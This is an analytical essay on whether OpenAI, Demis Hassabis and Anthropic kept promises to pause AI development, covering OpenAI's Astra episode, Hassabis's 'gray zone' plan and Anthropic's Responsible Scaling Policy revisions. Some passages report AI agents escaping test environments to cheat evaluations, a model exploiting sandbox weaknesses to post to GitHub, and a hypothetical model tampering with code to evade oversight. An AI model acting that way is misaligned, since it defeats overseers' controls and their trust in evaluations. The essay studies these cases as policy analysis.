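OpenAI's stronger defence is that the halt applies only to a model that has reached the threshold. If a model merely seems likely to reach it, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards, and OpenAI did considerably more than that. OpenAI could also argue that it had already "specified" its safeguards by publishing a list of stricter controls on 7 August itself, but this reading would make the rule almost worthless, because a company can always publish a list.

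But if the better defence is right, the strict rule never applied, because OpenAI had already judged the safeguards good enough and restarted its largest run by the time it confirmed that Astra was Critical. A lab that can choose when to confirm a finding can always avoid the rule this way, though there is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the confirmation for that purpose.

OpenAI also missed a smaller commitment. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It announced only on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, when Astra was already under suspicion, and it classified Astra under the old text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023. The timing invites suspicion because a company has a reason to replace a rule it finds burdensome.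 But the old text had no worked-out standard for Critical models, and OpenAI said it wanted to extend its safeguards across training, which could make the rules stricter.

No new version is known to have appeared by early December. The nearest thing is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which outlines its current safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, automatically stops work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures make it easier to stop but do not commit OpenAI to stopping when a model reaches a particular level of capability.

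It also matters who will apply the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this.

The missing text will matter most for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must also halt development if a model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. On the day Pachocki published his essay, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reported that people still set the research priorities, and that a person had to step in at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. That is short of the threshold, but OpenAI may reach it before long, and nobody outside the company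 knows whether the promise to halt will still apply then.

### Restraint or repair?

Sceptics think OpenAI would have had to stop in any case. Training a model in an environment it can break out of is dangerous, but it also makes the product worse, because a model that scores well by breaking out learns to do that instead of the task. Customers don't want agents that ignore restrictions either, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public would have to stop its models from hacking other businesses. On this view, OpenAI stopped to fix practical problems and described this as caution. Some of the fixes were also basic. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

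Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate but said the company had another self-interested reason for it, since more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He warned that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a lab.

Helen Toner took a more favourable view. She was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, so she had no obvious reason to flatter him. She called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. Labs use the word "pacing" for matching the speed of development to the state of their safeguards. In Toner's view, this means giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

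Under Toner's definition, a lab that stops because its test environment leaks has still stopped, so motive matters less. That is sensible if the aim is safer models. Motive matters more for predicting what OpenAI will do next time, when a model may be dangerous without any leak to repair or any victim to complain. The best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than repairs is that it held back the large run partly to gather evidence of alignment from smaller ones. The permanent burden of monitoring also supports this view. However, OpenAI decided that ten more days were enough after its August announcement, and it released Astra within a month of the first warning. The sceptics are probably right about why OpenAI stopped so quickly in July, but it is harder for them to explain everything it did in August.

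OpenAI also paused while its competitors carried on, though it could have cited them as an excuse to continue. Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. That dispute belongs with the promises to pause together. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

### A forecast from 2024

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, had considered a similar situation in August 2024. He imagined a lab that used AI models for most of its research and caught one of them tampering with the lab's code so that AIs could run without human oversight. He was not confident that the lab would switch the model off while it worked out what had happened. He thought the lab might well keep using it, because a single incident would persuade few people who were not already worried, and because stopping would let competitors catch up.

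OpenAI partly kept Altman's promise. It told the public, stopped some of its most valuable training and paid for more monitoring, but it also kept its products running and released a more capable model within weeks.

The July incident was an easier test than the one Shlegeris described. OpenAI's agents seem to have been cheating at an evaluation, not trying to escape human control permanently, so the company could treat it as a security and training problem. The agents were also not yet doing most of OpenAI's research. A lab in Shlegeris's scenario would lose nearly its whole research workforce by switching the model off, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is little evidence of whether it would accept that loss.

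### The verdict

OpenAI partly kept Altman's promise. If the promise was only to "take action", OpenAI kept it in full, but Altman chose those words after the action had begun, and almost any response would have satisfied them. The framework is the fairer measure because OpenAI wrote it before it knew what it would have to give up to keep it. OpenAI itself found that Astra had reached Critical capability. It stopped important parts of Astra's training for days or weeks, without waiting for its rivals, but never halted the model's development as a whole. The September incident showed that the safeguards OpenAI had accepted as grounds for resuming were not yet good enough.

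## Demis Hassabis's plan to pause before AGI

In March 2022 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, said on the lab's *DeepMind: The Podcast* that developers might stop making their systems more powerful shortly before AGI and use the time to understand what they had built. He was describing a more ambitious pause than OpenAI's in 2026, when the company stopped parts of its training to repair particular faults and resumed within weeks.

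Hannah Fry, the mathematician who presented the podcast, had asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had "a responsibility to hit pause at any point". He answered "Potentially", and said he had always imagined that as the field approached a "gray zone" before AGI, the best thing "might be to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems", so that researchers could analyse them in minute detail and perhaps even prove their limits mathematically.

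He added that all the world's greatest minds should probably be thinking about the problem at that point, and that he would urge the best mathematicians to do so. He had already talked to one of them, Terence Tao. By Hassabis's account, his message was that Tao might be working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, but that this was more pressing. He called the idea "Avengers assembled" for the scientific world and said it was a bit of a dream of his.

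Hassabis hedged the pause with "potentially" and "might", and he did not say who would pause, for how long, or who would decide that the gray zone had begun. He was firmer about what he would advocate, so the advocacy is best treated as a soft promise and the pause as a hedged intention.

The plan has the same appeal as Carl Shulman's late pause, but mathematicians can't prove that a system is safe without an exact statement of what it must never do, and nobody has written a satisfactory one for a general-purpose AI. That work could take many years, and it could have started early without a pause. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, asked why Hassabis wanted to wait for systems to start feeling strange before gathering the scientists, when he thought AGI might be only a decade away.

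### Have the signs appeared?

About ten minutes earlier in the interview, Hassabis had listed things he looked out for on the way to AGI, including a truly original idea, a new scientific theory "that ends up holding", and a system coming up with its own problem that it wanted to solve. He did not say that any of these would trigger a pause, but he tied the pause to getting close to AGI, so they are the best guide to when he would have thought it due.

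AI systems have produced original ideas by any ordinary standard. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. People chose that problem and supplied the test for a good answer, so the result could be called an efficient search. A year later OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved a problem left by Paul Erdős. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. That result is harder to explain as efficient search, because generations of mathematicians had tried everything they knew on the problem. Hassabis had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of work that could wait until AI was safe, but it was proved with AI before anyone had paused.

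The evidence that AI has produced a new scientific theory is much weaker. In October 2025 Google and Yale University reported that a model had predicted that a drug would make some tumour cells more visible to the immune system under certain conditions, and that experiments on human cells supported the prediction. The hypothesis was new, but it concerned one drug and was too narrow to count as a theory. A mathematical proof does not count either, because a scientific theory has to agree with experiments.

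In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a very demanding "Einstein test" for this kind of discovery, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). Researchers would give an AI only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. No system is known to have passed the test.

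Systems that choose their own problems are also hard to find. Even OpenAI's automated research intern works on priorities that people set. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes some unwelcome initiative in internal tests by the model that solved the Erdős problem. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which was to use GitHub, and OpenAI had cut off its internet access. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its test environment so that it could post the result to GitHub. The model found its own way to finish the task, but somebody else had set it.

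One of the three signs has clearly appeared, and the other two have appeared only in weak forms. But Hassabis introduced them with "perhaps" and "maybe", and never said that all three had to appear. His forecasts are better evidence of how close he thought the gray zone was. In 2022 he said he would not be very surprised if AGI came in the next decade or two. By 2025 he was saying five to ten years, and early in 2026 three to five. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that it would be two or three years, according to 程. If he expects AGI that soon, he can hardly maintain that the gray zone just before it is still far off.

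Hassabis has also changed what one of the signs means. In 2022 he treated an original idea as a sign that AGI was approaching, but by October 2026 he treated original thought as the most important requirement for AGI itself. Under that definition it can't serve as a warning, because it would appear only once AGI had arrived. The LessWrong commenter had raised a similar concern in 2022, asking how Hassabis could be sure that his signs would appear early enough to leave time for a pause before AGI.

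### From the 2023 letter to 2025

In March 2023, Hassabis refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He later told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that the moratorium would not have helped, because only the people who signed would have stopped. He said a useful pause would have to include the whole world, including China, and somebody would have to monitor it.

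Like Shulman, Hassabis worried that chips and data centres would keep improving during a pause. After a ten-year moratorium, he told Mallaby, a talented programmer in a garage would have as much computing power as a data centre has today, and the race would include people nobody had heard of. In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, and they all knew each other, which gave him some hope that they could cooperate.

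This objection also applies to his own plan. If DeepMind had stopped in the gray zone to spend years on mathematical proofs, chips would have kept improving and other labs would have kept training. His plan could avoid this problem only if the pause were short or nearly everyone joined it, and he had mentioned neither condition on the podcast.

In May 2023, Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He told Mallaby that he had thought hard about signing and would have liked another sentence on AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk.

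In June 2025 he still saw no reason to stop. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* reported that he told WIRED he did not think "today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk". He did worry about people misusing AGI and about whether its safeguards would hold, and he wanted nimble, international regulation. This was consistent with what he said in 2022, because he had only ever proposed pausing close to AGI. In 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and none of his signs had clearly appeared.

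### The July 2026 essay

By July 2026 Hassabis was less relaxed. In an essay that month, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that progress at the frontier was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. He was confident that researchers could deal with the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves "the time and space" to do it properly, which he said neither the field nor society was currently doing. His 2022 plan came from a very similar worry.

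Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. At first, labs would voluntarily give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before a lab could release it in the United States.

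Near the end of the proposal, Hassabis wrote that the system could become stricter if the situation required it, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say what would make a slowdown necessary, who would decide, or whether a lab could refuse. He was asking for an institution that could one day organise a pause, but he did not ask anyone to slow down that July.

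He seems to have worked hard to promote the idea. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs before he published it. He called the cyber risks of current AI systems "warning shots" and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Altman and Elon Musk called the plan thoughtful. Even David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar.

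The critics mostly objected that the industry would be funding its own supervision. Kahn pointed out that FINRA has a poor record of punishing large brokerages, and that a country could still build a dangerous model for its own military without submitting it for tests. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. Voluntary rules are also a problem for the slowdown, because the lab most eager to continue would be the most likely to refuse a request to slow down.

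Google also had something to gain from a pause, because it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic that summer and a company that is behind gives up less when everyone slows down. But self-interest doesn't explain Hassabis's position very well. In January, only weeks after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken its rivals, he had said he would support a pause if all the others joined.

His remarks in October are harder to fit with the essay. He told The Wall Street Journal that it was completely wrong to regulate things people did not yet fully understand, because they would almost certainly get the rules wrong and bad rules do more harm than none. Perhaps he was objecting to detailed laws that legislators were rushing to pass, not to tests that experts could update every few months. Still, he was now using a lack of understanding as a reason for governments to hold back, when in 2022 he had treated it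 as a reason to stop.

### Did Google DeepMind slow down?

Google DeepMind is not known to have slowed any model for the reasons Hassabis gave in 2022. It released Gemini 3.5 Pro very late, but the reported reasons concerned coding rather than safety. Google presented the model in May 2026 and promised it for June, then missed that date and another in July. Three of the lab's engineers told Fortune that the delay was caused by Google's failure to prioritize coding (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Bloomberg had also reported that Google held the model back because it did too badly on coding tests. Meanwhile, Google released three smaller models and said it had already begun training Gemini 4.

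The lab showed some caution in July, when it initially offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, only to governments and trusted partners. But this restricted access to a finished model, whereas Hassabis had talked about not making the models any stronger.

If anything, the lab helped to speed up the race. The success of Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare an internal "code red" in late 2025. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of a feeling that Google had to catch up. Hassabis's lab was plainly not pausing to study its systems as AGI approached, though this doesn't prove that he wanted to go faster.

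In September Shane Legg, another co-founder and senior figure at DeepMind, said that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. He called Dario Amodei's proposal for slower releases "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). He did not announce that DeepMind would adopt the proposal.

### The gathering of scientists

Hassabis is not known to have tried to assemble the world's best mathematicians to work on AI safety, although he had spoken to Tao by March 2022. In his 2026 essay he again called for "bringing the best minds together", and he told Axios that he wanted winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on the board of the standards body. They would oversee tests of new models, but the labs would keep training during the tests.

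The closest Hassabis has come to carrying out his plan is the DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026 with him, Legg and Google's James Manyika as directors. It publishes essays on AGI by researchers inside and outside Google, and its directors expect the contributors to disagree. The directors named loss of control over self-improving systems among their concerns. The essays may improve the debate, but publishing them falls far short of asking Tao and his colleagues to put aside their own work and prove things about a model that nobody is making more capable.

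### How much power did he have?

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders tried to limit Google's control over the lab by negotiating a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, summarising a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, reported that the agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI the lab created. The companies never made clear who sat on this board. The agreement seems to have covered AGI once it existed, but Hassabis wanted to pause before then.

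DeepMind tried for years to gain more independence from Google. Its founders suggested a non-profit legal structure, but Google refused and ended the talks in April 2021, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Hassabis had therefore already failed to win DeepMind the final say over its work when he spoke to Fry, eleven months after the talks ended.

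In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis, who led the combined lab, wrote in the announcement of the need to work "with greater speed" and to simplify decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

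The merger gave Hassabis formal authority over nearly all of Google's most advanced AI work, but it also made an order to stop that work much harder to give. In 2021 DeepMind was a research lab whose large losses Google paid for. By August 2026 Hassabis was calling it "the AI engine room of Google", and its Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users. Stopping work on better models would have let competitors take some of those users, and Google's management would probably have objected.

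One of the LessWrong commenters had predicted this problem soon after the podcast. The commenter feared that Hassabis was counting on an obvious warning sign, and on the safety committee to stop everything when it appeared. Press reports suggested to the commenter that the committee had never used its power and might be a rubber stamp. The commenter expected that Google "would simply ignore the committee" once serious money was at stake, and compared this with Facebook's treatment of WhatsApp. WhatsApp's founders had a great deal of money at stake in the deal and had obtained contractual promises from Facebook that the app would never carry advertising, but it did after they left.

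After the merger the commenter returned to say that there was no sign of the committee. The warning has largely proved right, though nobody is known to have asked the committee to stop anything. In February 2025 Google dropped another written commitment, a 2018 pledge in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons, which suggests that an old agreement about AGI would not have constrained it much either.

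Hassabis lost most of his remaining direct power in August 2026, three weeks after his essay. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the lab and become its chair, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the development of Gemini, would report directly to Pichai. "We have to accelerate all this work", Pichai wrote in the message.

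Hassabis said the decision was his own and would leave him free to "help influence what is to come". But one engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and other employees thought the lab was losing its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported the change alongside delayed models, departing researchers and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether or not he left willingly, Hassabis can now advise a pause but is no longer in a position to order one.

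### A promise to pause, or to argue for one?

On a critical reading, Hassabis kept only the easier part of what he said. He lobbied governments and wrote about the need for more time while his lab trained one model after another. When Fry asked about DeepMind's own responsibility, he answered "Potentially" and did not mention competitors or China. He added those conditions later, when rivals had caught up and stopping would have meant giving up much more.

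His defenders can reply that he never had a lone pause in mind. He spoke of "these systems" and of all the world's greatest minds, which would be an odd way to describe one company stopping work. Everything he has said since 2023 is consistent with this. He told Mallaby that a pause by a few volunteers would be useless, he supported a pause in 2026 if everyone joined, and his standards body is an attempt to make that possible. If he believes a lone pause would achieve nothing, he is not a hypocrite for declining to start one.

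The second reading fits his later views better, but it gives him too much credit for what he said in the interview. He was answering a question about DeepMind, which in early 2022 was one of very few labs near the frontier and could have slowed the field a good deal on its own. He may well not have considered whether the other labs would have to stop too. The first reading has a bigger problem, because it assumes he promised to pause, when he said only that a pause might be best.

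The verdict on the pause is "cannot be judged". Hassabis hedged the plan, left open who would stop, and gave no trigger that outsiders could agree on, even though by his own forecasts the gray zone must be close. The verdict on his advocacy is "partly kept". He pressed governments and rival labs for a way to slow down together before AGI, when it could still be useful. But he asked only for the means to slow down later, and by early December 2026 he was not known to have called for the pause itself or for the large gathering of scientists that was supposed to make use of it.

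## The Anthropic founders' promise to pause training

Hassabis hoped for a pause before AGI but never wrote a rule for one, whereas Anthropic's founders published a policy in September 2023 that committed the company to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. They removed that commitment in February 2026. They have never withdrawn a promise they made six months before the policy, to warn the world if it turned out that nobody could make advanced AI safe.

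### The promise to sound the alarm

The founders set out the earlier promise in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three possible situations. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI.

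If the pessimistic situation proved real, Anthropic would gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop people from developing dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" situation, it might instead push for more safety research and for "halting AI progress in the meantime". The founders warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, so they concluded that Anthropic should always assume it might be in one of these situations until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

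In the same essay, they said they planned to make public commitments about when Anthropic would develop more capable models. These commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

### How the rule would produce a pause

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program, for example, is ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist.

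A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

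Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely possessing a model, which thieves might steal or which might escape during internal use. Deployment measures dealt with the danger of letting people use it. The rule then worked as follows:

1. Anthropic tests a model during training, after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) and at least every three months.
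2. The tests include a safety margin, so that a model sets off a warning before it reaches the next level.
3. If there is a warning, Anthropic checks whether the containment measures for the next level are in place. If they are missing, it stops making the model more capable until they are ready.
4. Once the model is trained, Anthropic withholds it until the deployment measures are ready too. At ASL-3, experts must also have tried hard to misuse the model and failed to find a risk of catastrophe.

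The pause would last until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. It also covered gains from better algorithms, so Anthropic could not avoid it by improving its models without adding chips. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its own models would not become acceptable just because other companies' models were equally dangerous.

The one exception was that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

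The main gap was at the top of the scale, where Anthropic had not worked out what ASL-4 would require. It compared its approach to building an aeroplane while flying it, and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic openly discussed the pause at the time. When it announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the RSP and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

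### Where the rule worked

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer make a good case that there was little risk of the model helping a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Anthropic did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material.

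Anthropic (2026) later credited the RSP with making it develop these classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it is believable. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests, so product teams have reasons to put them off, and a rule requiring them before release overrides those reasons. Anthropic also found that it could meet the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, so this did not test whether it would accept a large one.

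Within months of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. But Anthropic is not known to have stopped a training run under the rule before dropping it.

### How the terms changed before 2026

Anthropic revised the RSP three times before the major rewrite, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs the changes. In October 2024 the company stopped treating a pass on the self-copying test as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. A pass would now prompt only further study and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this level of ability did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It also doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months, saying the old schedule had left teams too little time for thorough testing.

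In the same revision, Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a duty to show that a model was sufficiently far from each danger threshold. This was stricter in principle because it put the burden of proof on the company, but it gave outsiders less to check. Anthropic also made the exception for emergencies much wider. According to Williams and Freund, it could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

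In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each safety level's tests before reaching the level below. It activated ASL-3 less than two months later. The company had done part of what it promised by adding thresholds beyond ASL-3, for models that could help a state's weapons programme or automate AI research, but it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model hardly affected this. The argument is reasonable for that danger, but Anthropic will struggle to convince anyone that the standard constrained it, because it changed the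 standard so soon before having to meet it.

### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) bound the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer contained this commitment.

The company now separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group. The second group included most of the stronger measures that a more dangerous model would need, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

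| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes too dangerous for the existing safeguards | Pause training or delay release | Explain in a public report why the benefits justify going ahead, or hold back |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements at each threshold | Published goals that do not bind the company |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Keep the high standard, with an exception that Anthropic widened in 2024 | Start from a lower standard and raise it if competitors do or if Anthropic is clearly ahead |

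The goals are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress. It said it would try not to weaken a goal simply because it had failed to reach it.

Every three to six months, the company must also publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significant extra risk. It must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are already creating the same danger, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust is a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the company's directors.

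Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers then see a nearly complete text and publish their opinion, but they cannot stop a release.

Two promises to delay remained in an appendix. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors lack strong safeguards, the situation that worried Anthropic most.

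### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the new policy, Anthropic argued mainly that safety is a collective problem. Like Shulman, it expected the least careful developers to gain if only the careful ones stopped. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor, which quoted the remark, noted that Dario Amodei had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

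In its announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It would also eventually need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

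Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Williams and Freund add that the old rule discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force a pause, its assessors had a strong reason to find that it had not. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped to invent such policies, was particularly worried about this.

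Pressure from the Pentagon probably does not explain the change, although Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the change as following a Pentagon pressure campaign. That dispute was about how the armed forces could use Claude, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year.

### Had the condition been met?

The old rule required a pause only if a model reached a threshold and the matching safeguards were missing. Anthropic's best example of ambiguous evidence comes from the first biological threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.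 This ambiguity made it harder to persuade other people of the danger, but it gave Anthropic no reason to pause, since the safeguards for that threshold were already running.

At the next thresholds, by contrast, the strongest safeguards did not exist, so whether the promise required a pause depended on whether a model had reached those thresholds. Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It also admitted that in some cases its models had clearly approached thresholds and that it was unsure whether they had passed them.

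Under the 2024 rules, that kind of doubt counted against the company, because it had to show that a model was far enough from the next thresholds. Difficulty in measuring would therefore have brought a pause closer. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing or slowing the company just as much in some other way.

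According to the public record, the condition had not been met in February 2026, but the people who removed the rule thought it might be met soon. No one outside Anthropic confirmed the company's assessment of its models.

### Was dropping it justified?

The founders can say that they never presented the RSP as permanent. The first version included a process for changing it, and Anthropic announced this change openly, with reasons, before the company had refused to do anything the rule required. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They describe three choices. Anthropic could keep the rule and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the rule and use its exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the rule and explain why.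 They thought the third was the most honest, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other frontier lab explained its decisions in such a structured way or covered internal models so fully. METR, under an earlier name, had advised Anthropic on the first RSP. Its director, Chris Painter, told TIME that he also liked the emphasis on transparency, but he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed line goes from one small rationalisation to the next. He thought the change showed that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

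If Painter is right, Anthropic removed the rule in the very circumstances it was meant for. The founders had promised to pause if safeguards could not keep up, and one of their reasons for withdrawing the promise was that future safeguards would be too hard to build. Anthropic had already addressed competition in the 2023 footnote, so that concern was not new. The changes since then were that governments had done less than Anthropic hoped and that the drawbacks of a pause were no longer hypothetical.

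Critics can also cite Williams and Freund, who note that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to address the collective problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. They thought that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

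Anthropic had benefited from its reputation in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of the company's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He did not name the pause commitment, but it was Anthropic's best-known practice. Some of the people it attracted may feel that the terms changed after they joined. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was.

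The case for changing the policy is strong if a lone pause would do little good. It is a much weaker excuse for the original wording, because Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would pause only if others did. It chose instead to advertise that it would pause even if they didn't.

### The policy and the pauses since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it might pause even when the two promises in the appendix did not apply. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it narrowed the more serious biological threshold to models that can replace one of the few hundred experts able to design a new weapon.

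The hardest threshold to define has been the one for automated AI research, which also determines when the promises to delay apply. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled in speed if that gain takes one year.

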